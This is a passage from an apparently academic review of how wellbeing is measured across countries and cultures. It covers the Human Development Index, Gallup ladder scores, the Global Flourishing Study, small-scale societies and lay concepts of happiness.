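For income, the formula uses logarithms of the actual value and of both goalposts. Each doubling of income therefore adds about 0.105 to the income index, until the index reaches its maximum at $75,000. UNDP justifies the logarithms by saying that an extra dollar expands people's capabilities less when their income is higher.

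UNDP describes the Human Development Index as a summary of achievements and each of its dimensions as a proxy for capabilities. Life expectancy is a good proxy because hardly anyone who could live to 80 chooses to die at 50. Income is a weaker one because it is a resource, and people differ in what they can do with it. The index also leaves out much of what recurs on lists of capabilities, so a country where people have few friends, fear the police and cannot vote could still score very well.

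A national average also hides inequality. UNDP's inequality-adjusted version of the HDI lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. Other objective indices can also disagree with the HDI. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced an index of the quality of the relationship between people and nature, on which countries with very high human development average 0.61 and those with low human development average 0.62.

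### Country averages and individual answers

Countries' HDI scores usually correlate at between 0.7 and 0.8 with their average scores on the Cantril ladder in Gallup's data. Yin, Lepinteur and colleagues compared the two in more than 150 countries between 2005 and 2018. They found that the index was more closely related to people's evaluations of their lives than to their feelings, and that income was the most predictive of its three parts.

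This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that people adapt fully to deprivation. If they did, people in Benin would be as satisfied as people in Denmark, and the correlation would be close to zero. But answers to the ladder question may understate adaptation, because the image of a ladder makes people think of wealth. The World Values Survey asks a plain satisfaction question. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) found no significant correlation between a country's average satisfaction and the logarithm of its income in the survey's latest round. That round covers only 40% of the countries in Gallup's poll, so the choice of countries may explain some of the difference. Still, the evidence against adaptation is clearly stronger with the ladder question than with the satisfaction question.

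Even a correlation of 0.8 between country averages says little about individuals. Suppose that national averages on the ladder have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and that people in the same country differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation across everyone is then √(1.1² + 2²), or about 2.28. If we give each person in the world her country's HDI and correlate it with her own answer, the result is

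0.8 × 1.1 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 0.39

The index accounts for about 15% of the differences between individuals and 64% of the differences between country averages. Most of the differences between individuals come from factors such as temperament, marriage, illness and luck, which largely cancel out in national averages. The index can't predict differences between people in the same country, because they all have the same score.

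### Asking people about their capabilities

To study how capabilities relate to satisfaction in individual lives, researchers have to measure both in the same people, usually with questionnaires. Health economists developed one, the ICECAP-A, from interviews with British adults. Its five questions cover feeling settled and secure; love, friendship and support; independence; achievement and progress; and enjoyment and pleasure. Respondents report what they are able to have, for example that they "can have a lot of" enjoyment. The OxCAP-MH, written for people in mental health care, has 16 questions on matters such as housing, the risk of assault and freedom of expression.

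In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), the economist Paul Anand and his colleagues turned Nussbaum's list into survey questions and put them to about 1,000 British adults. Capabilities from many parts of life were associated with life satisfaction, in broadly the same pattern for men and women and for younger and older people. This supports the idea that Nussbaum's list contains things that matter to people by their own judgment. The survey cannot show that the list is complete, because it asked only about what was on the list.

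The ICECAP-A generally correlates moderately to strongly with life satisfaction, as its content would suggest. Someone who says she can have a lot of enjoyment is probably enjoying herself, and "feeling settled and secure" is a state of mind as well as an opportunity. In a comparison of six rich countries, the ICECAP-A overlapped most with a health questionnaire that has many questions about mood and relationships, and less with a standard one that deals mainly with mobility, self-care and pain. Its five questions seem to measure something close to what psychologists call wellbeing, so researchers should not treat its correlation with life satisfaction as agreement between a subjective measure and an objective one.

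When people are asked about their own capabilities, their answers can also again reflect adaptation to their circumstances. A woman who has never considered leaving her village may say that she is as independent as she wants to be. Concrete questions, such as whether she has been to secondary school or is afraid to walk alone at night, are less affected because she can answer them without judging how well her life is going.

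Evidence from outside Britain is growing, but most of it comes from rich countries. Anand and his colleagues later ran surveys in Italy and the United States, and other researchers have translated the OxCAP-MH into German for patients in Austria and into Luganda for use in Uganda. Few studies have yet tested capability questionnaires for measurement invariance, which studies of the SWLS have often failed to find.

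### Nineteen small-scale societies

The strongest challenge to the link between objective conditions and satisfaction comes from people whom Gallup seldom surveys. Galbraith and colleagues' main data come from 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, who live mostly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Researchers interviewed them in their own languages for a study of climate change, which included a single question about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Because only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study, the researchers estimated incomes from the value of people's manufactured goods, such as phones and cooking pots. At most sites, the estimate was under $1,000 per person a year.

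Average satisfaction across the 19 sites was 6.8. Four sites, in Guatemala (8.6), Brazil (8.4), Paraguay (8.2) and Chile (8.1), scored as high as the richest countries do in other polls. The lowest score was 5.1, in a farming district in Zimbabwe. Satisfaction rose with income, but from a much higher starting point than in Gallup's national averages. At an income of $1,000, the trend line through the 19 sites predicts a score of about 7.4, while the line through Gallup's averages predicts about 3.8.

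Differences in survey questions and income measurement explain some of this gap, but not all of it. Gallup uses the ladder question, and in the latest round of the World Values Survey the satisfaction question gave answers a full point higher than the ladder in the same countries. The income estimates also leave out livestock and everything that people grow or make for themselves. In an earlier study of 33 similar communities, cash income was $593 per adult, but total income, including crops, animals and forest products, was $2,174. Even at that higher figure, Gallup's line predicts a ladder score of only about 4.2.

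Galbraith and colleagues take the result as evidence that people can reach high satisfaction in ways that need little money. They point to social support, trust and time in nature, none of which has a market price. Wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals, whereas a model that also included each person's village explained 35%. The team does not know which features of the villages matter. In McGill University's *Surprising new evidence on happiness and wealth* (2024), Galbraith says that the important factors may differ between societies, or that a few may dominate everywhere.

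A defender of the capability approach can accept the survey's findings. A family with land, kin nearby and enough to eat may have most of what is on Nussbaum's list despite having almost no cash. On that reading, the survey is evidence against using income as a proxy for capability, including in the HDI, but not against the capability approach itself.

Galbraith and colleagues note that some of the communities struggle to meet basic needs and that many have suffered oppression. People there may be satisfied because they have learned to expect little, like the contented poor man in Sen's example, but this explanation does not fit the pattern across the sites very well. The farmers in Zimbabwe owned about $4 worth of manufactured goods per person, less than people at any other site, and were also the least satisfied. For the explanation to hold, people would have to have adapted to hardship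 in Guatemala but not in Zimbabwe.

The differences may also come from how people use the scale. The five highest averages are all from Latin America, and all six sites in sub-Saharan Africa fall between 5.1 and 5.8. The Latin American sites are mostly better off, but wealth does not fully explain the gap, since the site with the most goods per person, in the Ordos Desert in China, averaged only 5.3. The high scores could reflect warmer family lives or a greater readiness to give high marks, as could the unusually positive emotions that Latin Americans report in Gallup's polls.

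Some of the figures look odd. At the site in Ghana, the average was 5.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, which is possible only if nearly all of the 174 people answered 5 or 6. Each site had one researcher in charge, so the effects of a particular translation or interviewing style would look like differences between communities. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of satisfying and unsatisfying experiences, the average was 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. Galbraith and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison involving only four such sites could easily miss a real effect.

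Further data could separate these explanations. If people have found other routes to a good life, the most satisfied communities should also do well on functionings that researchers can measure without asking for opinions, such as children's growth, illness, and whether anyone comes to help in a crisis. If people have adapted, satisfaction should be high even where those functionings are poor, and people who have lived both in the village and elsewhere should rate village life lower than those who never left. To test for differences in scale use, interviewers could describe the same few imaginary people at every site and ask respondents to rate each one's satisfaction. If Guatemalan farmers give a described life an 8 and Ghanaian farmers give it a 5, differences in scale use are at least part of the explanation.

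Other studies of small-scale societies have had mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier research in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high wellbeing, with the most traditional Maasai group the most satisfied. *Happy just because*, a study of 474 adults in Bolivia, Cameroon and Indonesian Borneo, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Asked to explain their answers, participants mostly gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, as if moderate happiness needed no explanation. The most common reason was health, which suggests that some people had not fully adapted to illness.

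## Multi-country surveys

Most of what researchers know about the wellbeing of whole countries comes from a few large surveys in which people in many places answer the same questions. Those who claim that these surveys agree may mean any of three things. There is fairly good evidence that the same conditions predict wellbeing in each survey, poor evidence that the surveys rank countries in much the same order, and mixed evidence that the parts of wellbeing correlate in the same way everywhere.

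### Who takes part and what they answer

The Gallup World Poll supplies the data for the World Happiness Report. According to the report's website, Gallup interviews more than 100,000 people each year in about 140 countries and territories, usually around 1,000 in each, by telephone or face to face. Respondents are aged 15 or over. Besides the Cantril ladder and the yes-or-no questions about the previous day's feelings, they answer questions about their friends, their freedom, charity and corruption. Gallup excludes people in institutions such as prisons and care homes, and places too dangerous for interviewers. Because it draws a new sample each year, the poll can track changes in a country's average but not in individual people's lives.

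Academic teams in each country run the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has run about every five years since. Its seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022. The survey is mainly about religion, family, politics and trust, and has only two questions on wellbeing, one on life satisfaction, scored from 1 to 10, and one on happiness, with four possible answers. Because local teams have to find much of their own funding, coverage of poor countries is limited, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

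The Global Flourishing Study is newer and covers fewer countries, but includes many more questions. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe its first wave in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries, mostly in 2023, with samples ranging from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The plan is to survey the same people every year for five years, and the *Cohort update* of 2026 covers the second and third waves. The study's composite measure of flourishing, also known as the Secure Flourish Measure, is the average of twelve answers, each given on a scale from 0 to 10. Two questions cover each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

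The 22 countries hold about half the world's people. The organisers chose them for their large populations, variety of cultures and religions, and practicality for fieldwork, rather than at random. None is a low-income country. In Gallup's 2023 data, the average ladder score was 5.91 across these countries and 5.60 across all 142 that Gallup covered, so wellbeing in the study is probably slightly higher than in the world as a whole. Mainland China joined late, and its first answers date from 2024.

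### Conditions that predict wellbeing

The best-known model of national wellbeing uses six factors: income per person, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom, generosity and perceived corruption, the closest of the six to a measure of trust. Helliwell and colleagues fitted it to yearly national averages from 155 countries between 2005 and 2025. The table shows some of their coefficients as differences between two countries that are alike on the other factors.

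| Difference between the countries | Ladder (points out of 10) | Positive emotion (percentage points) | Negative emotion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person twice as high | +0.21 | no clear link | no clear link |
| 10 percentage points more people with someone to count on | +0.28 | +3.1 | −3.4 |
| 10 percentage points more people satisfied with their freedom | +0.15 | +3.9 | −0.9 |
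| Perceived corruption 10 percentage points lower | +0.07 | no clear link | −1.0 |
| Share of variation the whole model explains | 76% | 43% | 35% |

Ten more years of healthy life are associated with a ladder score 0.35 points higher, but not with more positive emotion. Having someone to count on and being free to choose predict all three measures, while income predicts only the ladder score.

The model explains about half as much of the variation in emotion as in ladder scores. Part of the reason is that researchers chose its factors for their links with wellbeing, especially with life evaluations, which favors the ladder. A model built to predict laughter and worry might include family life, working hours or local customs about showing emotion. Sampling error can't be the main reason, since a percentage based on 1,000 people typically has an error of no more than a point or two.

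Four of the six factors also come from the same interviews as the ladder scores, and one of them, satisfaction with freedom, is close to being a wellbeing question itself. Helliwell and colleagues tested whether using the same respondents explained the link between the factors and the scores by randomly splitting each country's respondents and using one half's answers to predict the other half's ladder scores. The coefficients shrank by less than 6%. This rules out the moods and personalities of particular respondents as an explanation, but not habits that a whole country shares, such as a greater readiness to give favourable answers, because these would affect both halves of its sample.

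The Global Flourishing Study compares individuals and finds several conditions associated with flourishing in nearly every country. On average across the 22 countries, people with jobs scored 7.20 on the composite, while unemployed people looking for work scored 6.51. Married people scored 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People who attended religious services more than once a week scored 7.67, and those who never attended scored 6.86. Adults who recalled childhood abuse scored about a third of a point lower than others with similar backgrounds, and they scored lower in every country with data.

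These differences vary widely in size between countries, and sometimes in direction. The gap between employed and unemployed people was 1.50 points in the United States and 0.09 in Kenya, where it could easily be due to chance. Married people scored lower than single people in India and Tanzania. More education went with higher scores in most countries, but with lower ones in Hong Kong and Australia. The cross-country averages match the direction of most of these links in individual countries, but are often far from their actual size.

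The measures disagree most in how they relate to income. In *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele (2025) reports that people in richer countries tend to place themselves higher on the ladder but find less meaning and purpose in life. He suggests that the West may have given up too much for economic gain, and that religious communities are worth keeping. His explanation would fit the pattern, but the 22 countries differ in too many ways to establish it, and the data do not show that economic growth reduces meaning.

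Ruggeri, Valenzuela-Catarí and colleagues (2026), in *Global Mental Wealth*, found something similar in a much wider range of countries. According to the study's preprint, *Global well-being in 2025*, 53,774 people in 92 countries answered questions about their mental health, finances and social lives. People with higher incomes and more education tended to have better mental health, yet poor results were especially common in higher-income countries. These findings are compatible because being richer than one's neighbours is different from living in a rich country. The study averaged fewer than 600 people per country, so its national figures are less precise than Gallup's.

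Surveys used to agree that wellbeing in many countries was high in youth, fell in middle age and rose again later. Ruggeri and colleagues no longer find this U-shape. In the Global Flourishing Study, the composite is flat at about 7.0 until age 50, then climbs to 7.36 among people over 80. *The declining mental health of the young* reports that distress falls steadily with age in all 44 countries of another survey, the Global Mind Project. On the ladder, however, Helliwell and colleagues find that people born since 1997 typically give the highest scores in every region. Some of this conflict may come from the choice of countries, as flourishing falls with age in Tanzania and Poland. But young people may also rate their lives highly on a ladder while being lonelier or more anxious than older people.

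### The order of countries

Finland leads the ladder ranking in the 2026 World Happiness Report with 7.76, ahead of Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica, and Afghanistan is last of 147 countries with 1.45. Sweden has the highest ladder score of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study. The next table compares some of these 22 countries on Gallup's ladder, averaged over 2023 to 2025, and on the study's composite.

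| Country | Ladder score | Place among the 22 | Composite score | Place among the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 1 | 7.10 | 13 |
| Israel | 7.19 | 2 | 7.87 | 2 |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 3 | 7.64 | 4 |
| Australia | 6.92 | 4 | 7.01 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 6.69 | 8 | 6.79 | 20 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 13 | 5.89 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 14 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 4.79 | 18 | 7.37 | 6 |
| India | 4.54 | 20 | 6.87 | 19 |
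| Egypt | 3.86 | 22 | 7.32 | 7 |

Israel, Mexico and India each rank nearly the same on both measures. Egypt ranks last on the ladder but seventh on the composite, while Sweden falls from first on the ladder to thirteenth on the composite. Across all 22 countries, the rank correlation, which compares places instead of scores, is 0.02, or −0.09 if the two questions about money are left out of the composite. A country's place on one measure therefore does not predict its place on the other.

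Eight countries have composite scores between 7.01 and 7.14, so their exact ranks mean little. This bunching does not explain the result, however, because the ordinary correlation between the scores is also close to zero, at about 0.06. With so few countries, these figures are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 but not with one of 0.7.

Yet *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which drew on surveys of 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, found a correlation of 0.75 between the ladder and its own composite of flourishing. Denmark ranked first on the ladder and 13th on the composite, a comparatively mild disagreement. Australia ranked third of 162 countries on this composite but 16th of 22 on the other flourishing index. The two indices differ in years, samples and questions, and the choice of questions evidently has a large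 effect on which countries appear to flourish.

Differences between samples can't be the whole explanation, because the Global Flourishing Study also included the ladder question. VanderWeele reports that Sweden ranked second on the ladder and 19th for meaning, based on the same respondents. VanderWeele and colleagues conclude that countries flourish in different ways. Rich countries tend to do well on life evaluation and financial security. Several middle-income countries, such as Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines, do better on meaning, relationships and concern for others.

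People in different countries also use response scales differently, which can affect the composite score. One item asks people how true it is that they always try to do good, even when that is hard. A modest person would hesitate to answer 10, however well she behaved. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading the averages as rankings, since translation, interview method and season also varied.

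Indonesia's high scores could reflect better lives or a habit of giving high marks, and it is hard to tell which. The country had the highest average of the 22 countries for happiness, meaning, gratitude and trust. But in the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, only 4.6% of Indonesians agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 62.8% of Swedes. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, by Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, cites these as the lowest and highest figures for the same set of countries. The question in the values surveys makes people choose between trusting most people and being very careful, so a habit of giving high marks cannot raise the result. Indonesians may have had different people in mind when they answered the two trust questions, but the contrast is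 a reason to doubt that the country's other high scores all reflect better lives.

Japan came last on about 20 indicators, including purpose, gratitude and having a close friend. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that a habit of choosing numbers near the middle of the scale fully explains this, because Japan also scores low on yes-or-no questions. However, modesty could lower scores on both kinds of question.

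Self-rated mental health also had no clear link with national income in a separate survey of 18 countries. *Health system use and experience among people with poor mental health*, which reports the survey, found that 4.7% of Nigerians rated their mental health as fair or poor, compared with more than 20% of people in the United Kingdom and 39.6% in China. These are ratings, not diagnoses, and people may differ in what they count as a mental health problem. In the Global Flourishing Study, self-rated mental health was among Tanzania's best results relative to other countries, and feeling depressed was among its worst.

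Ranking countries by daily emotion produces yet another order. Eight of the top ten countries in the ladder ranking are Western industrial ones. According to Helliwell and colleagues, six of the top ten for positive emotion are in Latin America, two are in Southeast Asia, and only one is in Western Europe. Armenia is in the middle of the ladder ranking, at 89th, but is among the ten countries where worry, sadness and anger are most common. The measures agree more closely on Afghanistan, which has the lowest ladder score and the least positive emotion in the world, and is among the five countries with the most negative emotion. Extreme hardship seems to limit how much the measures can differ.

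### How the parts of flourishing fit together

Countries with very different average scores could still show the same relationships between items. Egyptians and Swedes might differ in how happy and purposeful they are, even if happiness and purpose are equally correlated in both countries. Zambelli and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a network analysis of the 12 Secure Flourish items, using the first wave's 202,898 respondents.

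In a network of this kind, each question is a point, and a line joins two points if their answers are related even among people who answer the other ten questions alike. The strength of the line is a partial correlation. With three questions it is easy to calculate. If *x* and *y* are the two questions of interest and *z* is the third,

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

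In the whole sample, life satisfaction correlates at 0.41 with having a purpose. Both also correlate with feeling that what one does is worthwhile, satisfaction at 0.60 and purpose at 0.52. Controlling for that feeling reduces the correlation between satisfaction and purpose to about 0.13, so most of the link disappears among people who find their activities equally worthwhile. When Zambelli and colleagues controlled for all ten other questions, no link remained.

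They estimated a network for each country and then a common one. For the common network, they assumed that each country's correlations vary around a worldwide average, and they estimated both the average and the amount of variation. This method allows for chance differences between small samples, which would occur even if every country were the same.

Of the 66 possible links in the common network, 51 were clearly positive, and the other 15 were too close to zero to tell whether they were positive or negative. The strongest links were between questions from the same domain, such as the two about money worries (0.65) and the two about relationships (0.55). The strongest link between domains was between satisfaction with life and finding one's activities worthwhile (0.26). Happiness and satisfaction were the best-connected items, and the ability to give up happiness now for more later was the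 least connected.

Positive links fit the idea that the parts of wellbeing support one another, but a single underlying factor that raised all 12 answers would also make every partial correlation positive. The missing links are more informative than the positive ones because one factor alone cannot explain why purpose and satisfaction have no direct link, or why neither question about character is directly linked to satisfaction.

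Zambelli and colleagues report that the network fitted the data better than any of the factor models they compared it with. But the network used 61 links to reproduce 66 correlations, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. They also suggest that understanding one's purpose is related to satisfaction only when people's aims are worthwhile. The missing link between purpose and satisfaction means that purpose adds nothing to a prediction of satisfaction that already includes worthwhileness. It does not show that the relationship depends on whether people's aims are worthwhile.

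The national networks differed by much more than would be expected by chance. The correlations of mental health with life satisfaction and with happiness varied most, with standard deviations across countries of 0.19 and 0.18. If the average correlation between mental health and satisfaction is near the 0.47 found in the whole sample, about a third of countries would have correlations below 0.28 or above 0.66. The direct link between mental health and happiness was 0.36 in Australia, 0.03 in Tanzania and absent in Nigeria. Perhaps "mental health" means something close to happiness to many Australians, and the absence of illness to many Nigerians. The correlation between the two questions about money worries varied least, probably because the questions are so alike.

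The overall strength of the connections varied even more. The 12 items correlated with one another at 0.22 on average in Egypt and 0.23 in Kenya, but at 0.46 in the United States, 0.55 in Japan and 0.67 in Hong Kong. Padgett and colleagues found a similar pattern for the ladder, whose average correlation with the other questions ranged from 0.19 in Kenya to 0.67 in Hong Kong. A person's ladder score is therefore a much better guide to their other answers in Hong Kong than in Kenya.

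Willingness to give up happiness now for more later correlated at 0.61 on average with the other 11 items in Hong Kong, and at 0.14 in Egypt. A simple explanation is that some people in Hong Kong gave much the same number to every question. Health, friends and money might really depend on one another more in Hong Kong than in Egypt, but it is hard to see why willingness to delay happiness would be so closely tied to physical health and worry about food in one place and hardly at all in the other. The interview method may have contributed, since people answered on the web in some countries and to an interviewer in others. If people did answer this way, the countries where wellbeing looks most like a single thing may partly be those where people paid least attention to what each question was about.

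## What people in different cultures count as a good life

Surveys like the Gallup World Poll show how Egyptians and Swedes answer the same questions about their lives, but not whether either group would have thought of asking those questions. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes etic from emic research. Etic research takes an existing measure, almost always an American one, and tests whether it works elsewhere. Emic research starts from ideas that matter in a particular culture and builds measures from them.

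Only emic research, which studies a culture through its own concepts, can show that two cultures reached a concept separately. Someone who gives sensible answers to the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) has understood its statements, but she may never have judged her life as a whole until an interviewer asked her to. To learn whether people already judge their lives this way, researchers would have to ask how they think about their lives without first showing them the scale.

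Emic research can mislead too. Ideas spread through trade, religion and schooling, so two cultures may have the same idea because both got it from a third. Researchers also have to decide which local word to ask about, and they usually sort the answers into categories of their own.

### Definitions in people's own words

In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) asked 2,799 city-dwellers aged 30 to 60, "What is happiness for you?" The participants lived in 12 countries, including Norway, Hungary, Brazil, India and South Africa. The researchers split the replies into 7,551 definitions and sorted them by content. Another 48 people answered that happiness does not exist.

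About 58% of the definitions referred to circumstances, most often family and other relationships. The rest described states of mind, most often inner harmony, which covered peace of mind, balance and contentment. Inner harmony was the most common psychological definition in every country except Croatia, where satisfaction came first. None of the 12 countries is in East Asia, the region psychologists tend to associate with harmony.

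People agree less than this ranking suggests. The national figures add up to only 770 people, or 28% of the sample, who mentioned inner harmony. The share ranged from 12% in Croatia to 49% in Italy, and people also meant different things by it.

| Sample | Mentioned inner harmony | Of these, mentioned inner peace | Balance | Contentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 49% | 60% | 43% | 7% |
| South India | 35% | 52% | 8% | 59% |
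| United States | 23% | 41% | 20% | 55% |
| Norway | 19% | 23% | 70% | 8% |

A Norwegian who defined happiness as balance and a South Indian who defined it as contentment count as agreeing because the coders treated the two answers as equivalent. The two respondents may well have meant much the same thing, but they didn't make that judgment themselves.

Mentions of relationships varied even more. Family came up in the answers of 61% of Norwegians and 10% of Argentinians. Delle Fave and colleagues had expected people in collectivist countries to emphasise relationships, but Mexicans mentioned them much less than Norwegians did. The researchers suggest that people in traditional societies take family for granted because it is such a constant part of life. If that is right, how often people mention something is a poor measure of how much it matters to them.

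### Words for happiness

Only 13 of the 7,551 definitions mentioned luck, but dictionaries often include it when they define happiness. For *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013), Oishi, Graham and colleagues asked collaborators in 30 nations to look up the local word closest to "happiness" in the most authoritative dictionary they had. Luck or good fortune appeared in the definitions from 24 nations. The exceptions were the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya.

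In American English, "happiness" once meant good fortune too. Webster's dictionary listed this sense from at least 1850 and first marked it as archaic in 1961. In American books, "happy nation" was nearly three times as common as "happy person" before 1920, but "happy person" was more than five times as common afterward. Oishi and colleagues conclude that Americans came to think of happiness as an inner feeling, whereas most of the world had thought of it as good fortune.

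This is good evidence about the word, but weaker evidence about what people think makes a life go well. The Norwegian *lykke* can mean fate, luck, good living conditions or a deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment. A Norwegian who uses it to describe a lottery win need not think that a good life is a matter of luck, just as an English speaker can use "happy" to mean "fortunate" in "happy coincidence" without holding that view.

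The choice of word can still affect survey results. Across 29 nations, the more prominent luck was in the dictionary definition of happiness, the less often people reported happiness to Gallup (r = −0.41). The linguist Anna Wierzbicka offers a possible reason in *‘Happiness’ in cross-linguistic and cross-cultural perspective* (2004), arguing that English speakers use "happy" much more freely than Poles or Russians use the nearest words in their languages, which suggest a rarer state. A Pole may therefore feel as good as an American but be less likely to call herself happy. *Whatʼs wrong with “happiness studies”?* (Wierzbicka, 2011) extends the comparison to the French *bonheur* and the German *Glück*. The Chinese *xìngfú*, another common translation, means something like a belief that one is loved and cared for, so it concerns other people as well as the speaker's mood.

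Wierzbicka and her fellow linguist Cliff Goddard also think that some meanings exist in every language. They list about 65, including GOOD, BAD, FEEL, WANT and LIVE, and use them to explain words such as "happiness" that have no exact equivalent in other languages. Other linguists dispute the list, which rests on detailed study of a small share of the world's languages. Even if it is correct, some languages may have no word for wellbeing, in the sense of what is good *for* someone rather than simply good. Their speakers could probably express that idea, but they may not already have it.

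### Measures from outside the West

The Interdependent Happiness Scale comes from Japan, and its nine statements are about relationships, calm and being ordinary (Hitokoto and Uchida, 2025). One is about doing what you want without causing trouble for others, and another is about being as happy as the people around you. A shop assistant might have a modest income, no great worries, a contented family and neighbours who live much as he does. He would score high on this scale, but he might hesitate to agree with the SWLS statement that the conditions of his life are excellent.

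In practice, the two scales overlap considerably. Among more than 200 Japanese students, they correlated at 0.61, or about 0.73 after correcting for measurement error, assuming reliabilities of around 0.82 and 0.86. Life satisfaction and eudaimonia were about that closely correlated in Margolis and colleagues' data. The remaining variation does not seem to be only noise, since *Determinants of Interdependent Happiness Focusing on the Role of Social Capital* reports that norms of reciprocity and confidence in institutions predicted interdependent happiness but not SWLS scores.

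Gardiner and colleagues compared the Japanese scale with an American one, the Subjective Happiness Scale, which has four questions about whether one is a happy person. Their 15,368 participants, mostly students, came from 63 countries. The two scales correlated positively in every country, with an average correlation of 0.59, and the latent correlation in the whole sample was 0.79. Within individual countries, the latent correlation ranged from 0.97 in Hungary to 0.36 in Uganda and 0.31 in Indonesia.

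The reliability of the American scale also varied more between countries, from 0.59 in Senegal to 0.94 in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for the Japanese scale. Gardiner and colleagues infer that the American idea of happiness makes less sense in societies that differ more from the United States, and that the Japanese idea may be closer to universal. The design of the scales explains part of the difference. The fourth American question describes unhappy people and asks how far the description fits, so a happy person has to give a low number. In Kenya, Pakistan and Vietnam, answers to this question were almost unrelated to answers to the other three. The Japanese scale has no reversed question, and it has more than twice as many items, which also tends to raise reliability. But the reversed question is not the whole explanation, because in Senegal and India answers to the other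 three questions were also only weakly related to one another.

The Japanese scale is only partly an independent discovery, because Hitokoto and Uchida knew the Western measures well and wanted to add what those measures left out. They wrote 29 candidate statements with other researchers, guided by existing theories of how East Asians and Westerners differ, and chose nine that reflected a single factor. They then checked the scale against the SWLS and measures of affect.

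In other measures, people rate their family's life instead of their own. The psychologist Kuba Krys and his colleagues, for example, have reworded the SWLS in this way. A high correlation between the two versions would not be very informative because their statements are nearly the same, so comparing how much people value their own happiness and their family's is more useful. In 49 countries, Krys and colleagues found that people almost everywhere valued their family's happiness slightly more than their own, and that the difference was no larger in more collectivist countries.

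Tim Lomas and his colleagues added questions about balance and harmony to the Gallup World Poll in 2020. In nearly every country, most people said they would prefer a calm life to an exciting one. People who felt their lives were in balance also tended to place themselves higher on the Cantril ladder. Balance was especially common in rich Western countries, so it does not seem to be a distinctly Eastern form of wellbeing, even if it gets more attention in Eastern traditions.

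### How much happiness people want

All these scales treat a higher score as better. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested whether people agree in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem people would choose if they could have any level, how long they would like to live, and how intelligent they would like to be. According to Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, the larger study covered 27 countries, and most people chose about 70% to 80% of the maximum for happiness, health and freedom.

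People in what Hornsey and colleagues call holistic cultures, where traditions of thought emphasise contradiction and change, wanted less of everything for themselves than people in other cultures did. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that collectivism probably does not explain this. A reluctance to choose high numbers on rating scales doesn't fully explain it either, because people in holistic cultures also chose shorter lives and lower IQs, which are measured in years and IQ points. The difference between cultures disappeared when the question was about the ideal society. Perhaps people in holistic cultures think it greedy to ask for too much for themselves, or expect misfortune to follow great happiness.

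Krys and colleagues have since argued that the wish for maximum happiness is especially characteristic of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Even there, this wish is far from universal, since most people who saw the standard ladder in Nilsson and colleagues' British experiment did not choose its top rung. If the Japanese want less satisfaction than Danes, an average of 7 could be closer to what people want in Japan than in Denmark.

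VanderWeele, by contrast, has stated that nearly everyone in the 22 countries of the Global Flourishing Study rates its domains of flourishing as very important. This is evidence against the idea that some cultures care nothing for happiness, health or relationships. But high ratings are easy to get, because the researchers supplied the list and people can rate everything on it as very important without giving anything up. People may also rate something highly only as a means to something else, such as health because they need it to work, or money because their children need shoes. Nor do the ratings show how much of each good people want or what they would have added to the list. Asking people to choose between goods, or to make their own list before seeing one, would reveal more.

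### Whether a bad person can be happy

Some philosophers have thought that nobody can live well without being morally good. If ordinary people agree, a scale that measures only feelings and satisfaction leaves out part of what they mean by happiness.

In 2017, the philosopher Jonathan Phillips and his colleagues tested whether moral judgments affect whether people call someone happy. They used stories about people who feel good nearly every day and are highly satisfied with their lives. In two versions of one story, a children's nurse feels this way either because she helps her patients or because she is poisoning them. *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) reports that participants rated their agreement that the character was happy from 1 to 7, with averages of 6.34 for the good characters and 5.44 for the bad ones. Phillips and colleagues had excluded anyone who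 did not accept that the character felt good and was satisfied, so they took the gap to show that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral.

Kneer and Haybron point out that 5.44 is still well above the midpoint, so most participants thought that wicked people can be happy. They also suspect that many participants could not believe the story's claim that someone who poisons children is untroubled.

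In *The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024), 283 Americans compared three wrongdoers, whose actions their own societies accepted, with equally cheerful counterparts. One pair was a slave owner in the American South who sleeps well at night and a doctor. Participants rated the wrongdoers as much worse people, by about two standard deviations, but only slightly less happy (0.36 standard deviations) and slightly less likely to be "doing well" (0.43). Even these small gaps came from about a quarter of the participants, while the rest gave both characters the same score. But the wrongdoers scored a full standard deviation lower on leading "a good life".

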